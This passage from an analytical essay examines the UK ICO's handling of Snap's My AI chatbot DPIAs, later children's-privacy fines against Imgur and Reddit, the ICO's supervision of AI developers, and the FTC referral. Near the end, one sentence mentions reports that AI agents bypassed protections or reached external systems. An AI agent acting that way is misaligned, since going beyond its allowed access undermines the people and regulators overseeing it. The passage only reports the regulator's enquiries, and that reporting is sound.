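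The early DPIAs also described security measures too vaguely. Snap claimed its policies on data minimisation and purpose limitation virtually eliminated the risk of someone tracking the content of conversations, but did not explain what the policies were or how they did this. The fifth DPIA described specific controls, including limits on staff access, users' ability to delete their data, and moderation that keeps "certain sensitive topics" out of long-term storage. Bird & Bird and Morgan and colleagues both advise writers not to cite other documents without explaining their relevance.

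For each risk, Snap now also recorded the alternative measures it had considered and why it thought them unnecessary, inappropriate or infeasible, which none of the first four DPIAs had done. The ICO treated these entries as evidence of how thoroughly Snap had analysed the risks, but its decision names none of the alternatives. An obvious one would have been to let everyone remove My AI from the top of the chat feed, since its fixed position there created one of the seven risks.

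### The warning that Snap removed

In its first three DPIAs, Snap relied on the just-in-time notice, a short message shown when someone first opens My AI, to tell users not to share confidential or sensitive information. Snap removed that instruction from the notice in May 2023. In the fourth DPIA, dated 26 May, Snap wrote that the notice described My AI as "an experimental chatbot" and that the instruction was on a support page. Snap did not explain the change, although there was evidence that users were sharing special category data with the chatbot.

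Snap had shown the instruction to every new user. After the change, users had to look for the support page to find it, which most teenagers probably didn't do.

The ICO found the fifth DPIA compliant as of 22 November, but Snap did not release the revised notice it relied on, with the instruction restored, until 18 December on Apple devices and 22 December on Android devices. The law allows this because Article 35 requires a DPIA to describe the measures "envisaged", and a DPIA written before a launch can describe little else. But My AI was already in use, and people who first opened it between May and December could have seen a notice without the instruction. The decision does not record whether Snap showed them the new one.

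A writer can help keep a DPIA accurate by recording whether each measure is planned or in place, when it took effect, and who must update the DPIA if the measure changes. At Snap, the person who edited the notice may not have known that a DPIA depended on its wording.

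## What the outcome told others deploying generative AI

In the ICO's statement of 21 May 2024, Stephen Almond said the investigation "should act as a warning shot for industry". He told organisations to assess and reduce the risks of generative AI "before bringing products to market", and said the ICO would use all its enforcement powers, including fines. But Snap had released My AI almost nine months before it produced an acceptable DPIA. The ICO did not fine Snap or order it to do anything, and the chatbot stayed available in the UK.

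Some commentary makes the outcome look clearer than it was. Malcolm Dowden of Pinsent Masons wrote that the ICO had found "no infringement of Articles 35 or 36". That is right about Article 36, but on Article 35 the ICO found only that Snap complied as of 22 November 2023. The same article describes the ICO as "concluding that there had been infringements" in October 2023, although it notes elsewhere that those views were provisional.

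The ICO never made a final finding on whether the four DPIAs that Snap wrote around the launch complied with the law. It contributed to confusion about this by putting its analysis of the fifth DPIA under the heading "Non-Infringement Findings". It also wrote several times that Snap had "now" carried out a proper assessment, which suggests that it still thought poorly of the earlier ones. The case therefore doesn't prove either that a thin DPIA is lawful or that Snap broke the law.

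### Whether the ICO could still have fined Snap

Ruth Boardman's analysis for Bird & Bird implies that the lack of an order against Snap is weak evidence of how the ICO would treat the next company that assesses its risks late. A fine can still serve a purpose after a company complies, even though an order no longer does.

The statute supports Boardman's view. It allows the ICO to fine a controller that "has failed, or is failing" to meet its duties, wording that appears in the ICO's *Penalty Notice to MediaLab.AI, Inc* (2026). A company that replaces a bad DPIA with a good one may therefore still be open to a fine for the earlier failure.

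To fine Snap, the ICO would have needed a final finding that the early DPIAs broke the law. It would also have had to send Snap a notice of intent proposing a fine and giving reasons for it. The ICO's account of the investigation mentions only the preliminary enforcement notice, so the ICO seems never to have formally proposed a fine. It may have thought a fine too harsh because the technology was new and Snap fixed the problem within seven weeks of the preliminary notice, but that is a guess.

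### Snap as a model for dealing with the regulator

Dowden sees the case as an example for other companies. He points out that Snap persuaded the ICO to change its mind about which Snap company was the controller and whether the early DPIAs had recorded the risk to teenagers correctly, rather than simply adopting what the ICO prescribed. He advises companies to engage "early, positively and proactively".

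Within months of the preliminary notice, Snap had given the ICO a far better DPIA, restored the warning about sensitive information, and let parents switch the chatbot off. A contested order might have taken years to achieve as much.

Snap met the ICO only the day after releasing My AI to everyone, which was hardly early, and then declined to hand over its DPIA. By refusing, it gained less than three weeks. Boardman observes that a company can withhold very little once it receives an information notice, and that cooperating informally is often more helpful to the company. Most of Snap's conduct that is worth copying came after October 2023.

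Boardman also advises companies that write many DPIAs to keep a short entry-level form for minor projects separate from the full DPIA, so that nobody uses the short form for a project like My AI. They should also set up an automatic check that sends any DPIA with high residual risk to a person for review. Such a check would probably have caught Snap's error the first time.

Finally, she suggests using large language models to spell out the reasoning that the ICO wants to see. This could save a lot of work, but it could also defeat the purpose. The High Court's test in *Bridges* requires reasonable enquiry, but a language model can write a convincing paragraph about a risk that nobody at the company has looked into.

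### The case for launching first

A less flattering reading is that Snap showed other companies they could launch first and assess the risks later. *ICO steps up GenAI warning despite Snapchat let off*, from the trade publication Decision Marketing, includes this criticism in its headline but does not develop it.

A company that delays a launch to finish its DPIA loses time to its competitors, so waiting makes little commercial sense if the worst consequence of launching with a poor DPIA is having to write a better one. The later assessment is also likely to be less useful. By then the company has built the product, signed contracts with suppliers and attracted users, so alternatives that would have been easy to adopt at the design stage look infeasible. Nor does a later assessment help the teenagers who had already typed things into My AI that they would have left out if they had understood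 where the data went.

Snap, however, could not have known how the case would end. For more than seven months it faced a possible order that would have taken My AI away from its UK users. It also had to pay lawyers, send executives to a hearing and deal with the publicity. For many smaller companies, that would be a strong reason to assess the risks properly before launch, though a very large one might accept it as a consequence of moving fast.

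At about the time it closed the Snap case, the ICO was also asking Microsoft about the safeguards for Recall before its launch, Decision Marketing reported. The feature takes a screenshot of a user's laptop every few seconds.

### Two fines for missing assessments

The ICO has since fined two companies partly for failing to assess risks to children. Neither case involved generative AI, but both bear on whether a company can avoid a penalty by correcting its failures later.

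The first was MediaLab, the American owner of the image-sharing site Imgur, which the ICO fined £247,590 in February 2026, including £82,215 for not carrying out a DPIA. MediaLab had blocked UK users from Imgur on 30 September 2025 and promised to carry out a DPIA focused on children before restoring access. Much as with Snap, an order would therefore have had little left to stop, but the ICO still fined MediaLab for the four years before the shutdown.

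The second fine was much larger, at £14,472,500 according to the ICO's *Reddit, Inc* (2026). Reddit had assessed the risks to children in January 2025, more than a year before the penalty, but the ICO's *Reddit issued with £14.47m fine for children's privacy failures* (2026) still lists having no DPIA before then as one of two main failings. The other was that Reddit had no lawful basis for using the data of children under 13. Its terms barred these children from the site, but it did not check their ages.

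Leiu's *ICO's age assurance expectations and the £14.5m Reddit fine* describes Reddit's missing DPIA as a standalone ground for enforcement. It reports the ICO's estimate that about 537,000 children used Reddit in 2024, about 226,000 of them under 13. According to Reed Smith's *UK ramps up underage user restrictions and enforcement*, Reddit argued that under-13s were only about 1% of its users, but the ICO looked at the absolute number. A company in Snap's position should expect the same response if it argues that most of its chatbot's users are adults.

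Reed Smith also report that the ICO gave "neutral" weight to improvements Reddit made after the period under investigation or to comply with the Online Safety Act, a separate UK law on harmful content, so these neither raised nor lowered the fine. But MLex's *Reddit's £14.5m UK privacy fine was cut by almost a fifth* (2026) reports that the ICO reduced the fine from £17.6 million after considering the company's representations.

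Reddit appealed on 1 April 2026, and the tribunal listed a hearing for March 2027. Wraight (2026), in *ICO's £14.47m fine on Reddit becomes final as appeal is withdrawn*, reports that the ICO announced on 4 December that Reddit had dropped the appeal, and that the company must pay in full. Reddit told Smalley (2026), in *Reddit agrees to nearly $19 million fine*, that it still disagreed with the decision. Because Reddit withdrew, no tribunal will test the ICO's reasoning in this case.

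| Company | Assessment of risks to children | Use of under-13s' data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snap (My AI) | Four provisionally inadequate DPIAs; an accepted one almost nine months after launch | ICO did not examine the lawful basis for My AI | No fine or order |
| MediaLab (Imgur) | None | Unlawful | £247,590 |
| Reddit | None before January 2025 | Unlawful | £14,472,500 |

The Reddit fine shows that writing a DPIA late does not undo the earlier failure, which makes launching before writing one much riskier than it looked in 2024. But the two cases differ. Snap had a thin DPIA before launch, and it did mention teenagers. Snap's gap also lasted months, while Reddit had no meaningful age checks from May 2018 to July 2025. The size of Reddit's fine reflects its unlawful use of young children's data as well as the missing DPIA.

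None of the three cases settles what happens to a company that writes a poor DPIA on time. A DPIA that lacks the required contents does not satisfy Article 35, but the ICO has yet to fine a company for this in a case like Snap's. Companies could mistakenly conclude that almost any document will protect them from a fine.

### How the ICO has supervised AI developers

The ICO has mostly continued to negotiate over generative AI. In *We're influencing change to AI products and services* (January 2026), it reported that its engagement had changed products at Microsoft, LinkedIn and Meta. Some of those changes stopped the use of data until the organisation could meet its legal obligations, much as the order proposed for My AI would have done.

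The ICO also set up a programme in 2025 to supervise 11 developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that products like My AI run on. *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) reports that the ICO chose the developers based on their risk of breaking the rules, their UK market share and their use of higher-risk training data. On 8 October 2026 the ICO announced that ten of them had made or committed to changes: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Cohere, Stability AI and DeepSeek. The changes should give people clearer information about how their data is used and better ways to exercise their rights, and should lead to tougher checks on the developers' safeguards.

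"Made or committed to make" includes both completed changes and promised ones, and the ICO is still monitoring whether the companies keep their commitments. The eleventh developer was Elon Musk's xAI. The ICO paused its supervision of xAI when it opened a formal investigation into the company's Grok chatbot, and that investigation is still under way. So the ICO does go beyond negotiation with generative AI companies, but it is not yet clear from the Grok case how far it will go.

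OpenAI, Microsoft and Google have all supplied technology for My AI. A company that builds a chatbot on their models benefits if these suppliers handle data better, but it remains the controller for its own product and must write its own data protection impact assessment. OpenAI, for example, cannot judge whether pinning a chatbot above a teenager's conversations with friends encourages oversharing. The ICO also said developers still struggle to comply with the law because of the way they train their models, and it is raising this with the government. A company deploying a model shouldn't assume the ICO has approved the model.

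Alongside its announcement, the regulator set out expectations for generative AI developers on five topics, including transparency, lawful basis and people's rights over their data. In *Mind the gap*, Jameson compares these expectations with the EU's approach and calls the regulator by its new name, the Information Commission.

The ICO is now turning to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. It has made enquiries about reports that agents bypassed protections or reached external systems, and has opened a six-week call for evidence. Richard Nevinson, its director of technology regulation, said that autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance". Agents will make the first part of a DPIA harder to write, because an agent that chooses its own tools may not send data along fixed routes. My AI did, so Snap could list the data that OpenAI and Microsoft received.

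Companies that sell software to schools had trouble assessing the risks of much simpler products. The ICO audited 28 of them in 2024 and 2025, and Leiu reports in *ICO spotlight on Edtech* that over 40% had no DPIA, while around 80% had DPIAs that lacked detail. These shares total more than 100%, so they presumably overlap or use different totals. Many of the companies with no DPIA wrongly believed that they were only processors, acting on a school's instructions. In several cases, providers were using children's data to train AI features, which is the sort of use that makes a company a controller with its own duty to assess the risks. The ICO made 596 recommendations, and the providers accepted 98% of them. The acceptance rate is encouraging, but the need for so many recommendations suggests that the ICO's warning had not reached this part of the market.

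### What the 2025 Act added for children

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 introduced the duty to consider "children's higher protection matters", broadly children's particular needs and vulnerability. It added the duty to Article 25 of the UK GDPR, which requires controllers to build data protection into the design and default settings of their products. Leiu notes that, according to the ICO's guidance, a service that conforms with the Children's Code meets the duty.

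In 2023, the ICO already had to take the Code into account when judging a service's compliance. Companies now also have an express statutory duty to consider these matters in the design itself. If Snap launched My AI today, a thorough DPIA would not be enough. The ICO could also ask why the design put the chatbot at the top of every child's chat feed, and it can fine a company for breaching Article 25, as it can for Article 35.

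Regulators are still scrutinising how Snapchat protects children more generally. Addleshaw Goddard's *An analysis of the ICO's Reddit decision and Ofcom's comparable powers* reports that in March 2026 the ICO asked several platforms, including Snapchat, to show how well they check users' ages. In the same month the European Commission opened an investigation into whether Snapchat protects minors properly, partly because it relies on users to state their own age. Neither inquiry is about My AI, but both are relevant to it because its safeguards for teenagers depend on Snap knowing which users are teenagers.

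### A sound assessment and a safe product

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, examined My AI's effects on young users rather than Snap's documentation. On 16 January 2025, almost eight months after the ICO closed its case, the FTC announced that it had referred a complaint about My AI to the Department of Justice. Its investigation grew out of a review of Snap's compliance with a 2014 settlement. In its *Statement of the Federal Trade Commission In the Matter of Snap, Inc* (2025), the FTC wrote that the complaint concerned "allegedly resulting risks and harms to young users". It said it had found reason to believe that Snap was breaking the law or about to.

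The FTC did not publish the complaint, so outsiders could not weigh its evidence. Ferguson (2025), one of the commissioners, objected in *Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson In the Matter of Snap, Inc* that the complaint misapplied the FTC Act and conflicted with the First Amendment, which protects free speech. He called the meeting that approved it "farcical" and had not taken part. He promised a fuller statement if the Justice Department filed the complaint in court. Donald Trump had by then picked him to lead the FTC. His objections were legal, and he did not address whether My AI was safe for teenagers.

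Snap also disputed the facts. In the Los Angeles Times' *FTC refers Snap complaint alleging its chatbot harms young users*, a spokesperson said that the company had "rigorous safety and privacy processes", and that the complaint was based on inaccuracies and did not identify "any tangible harm". The referral was an allegation and does not establish that My AI hurt anyone. It left the next step to the Justice Department.

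It also does not contradict the ICO, which had accepted that Snap's DPIA was adequate without deciding whether My AI was safe. The DPIA itself rates the risk of teenagers seeing unsuitable content as medium, even after Snap's safeguards. Snap's reply about tangible harm might help it in an American court, but not under Article 35, which requires a company to assess the risk before anyone has come to harm.
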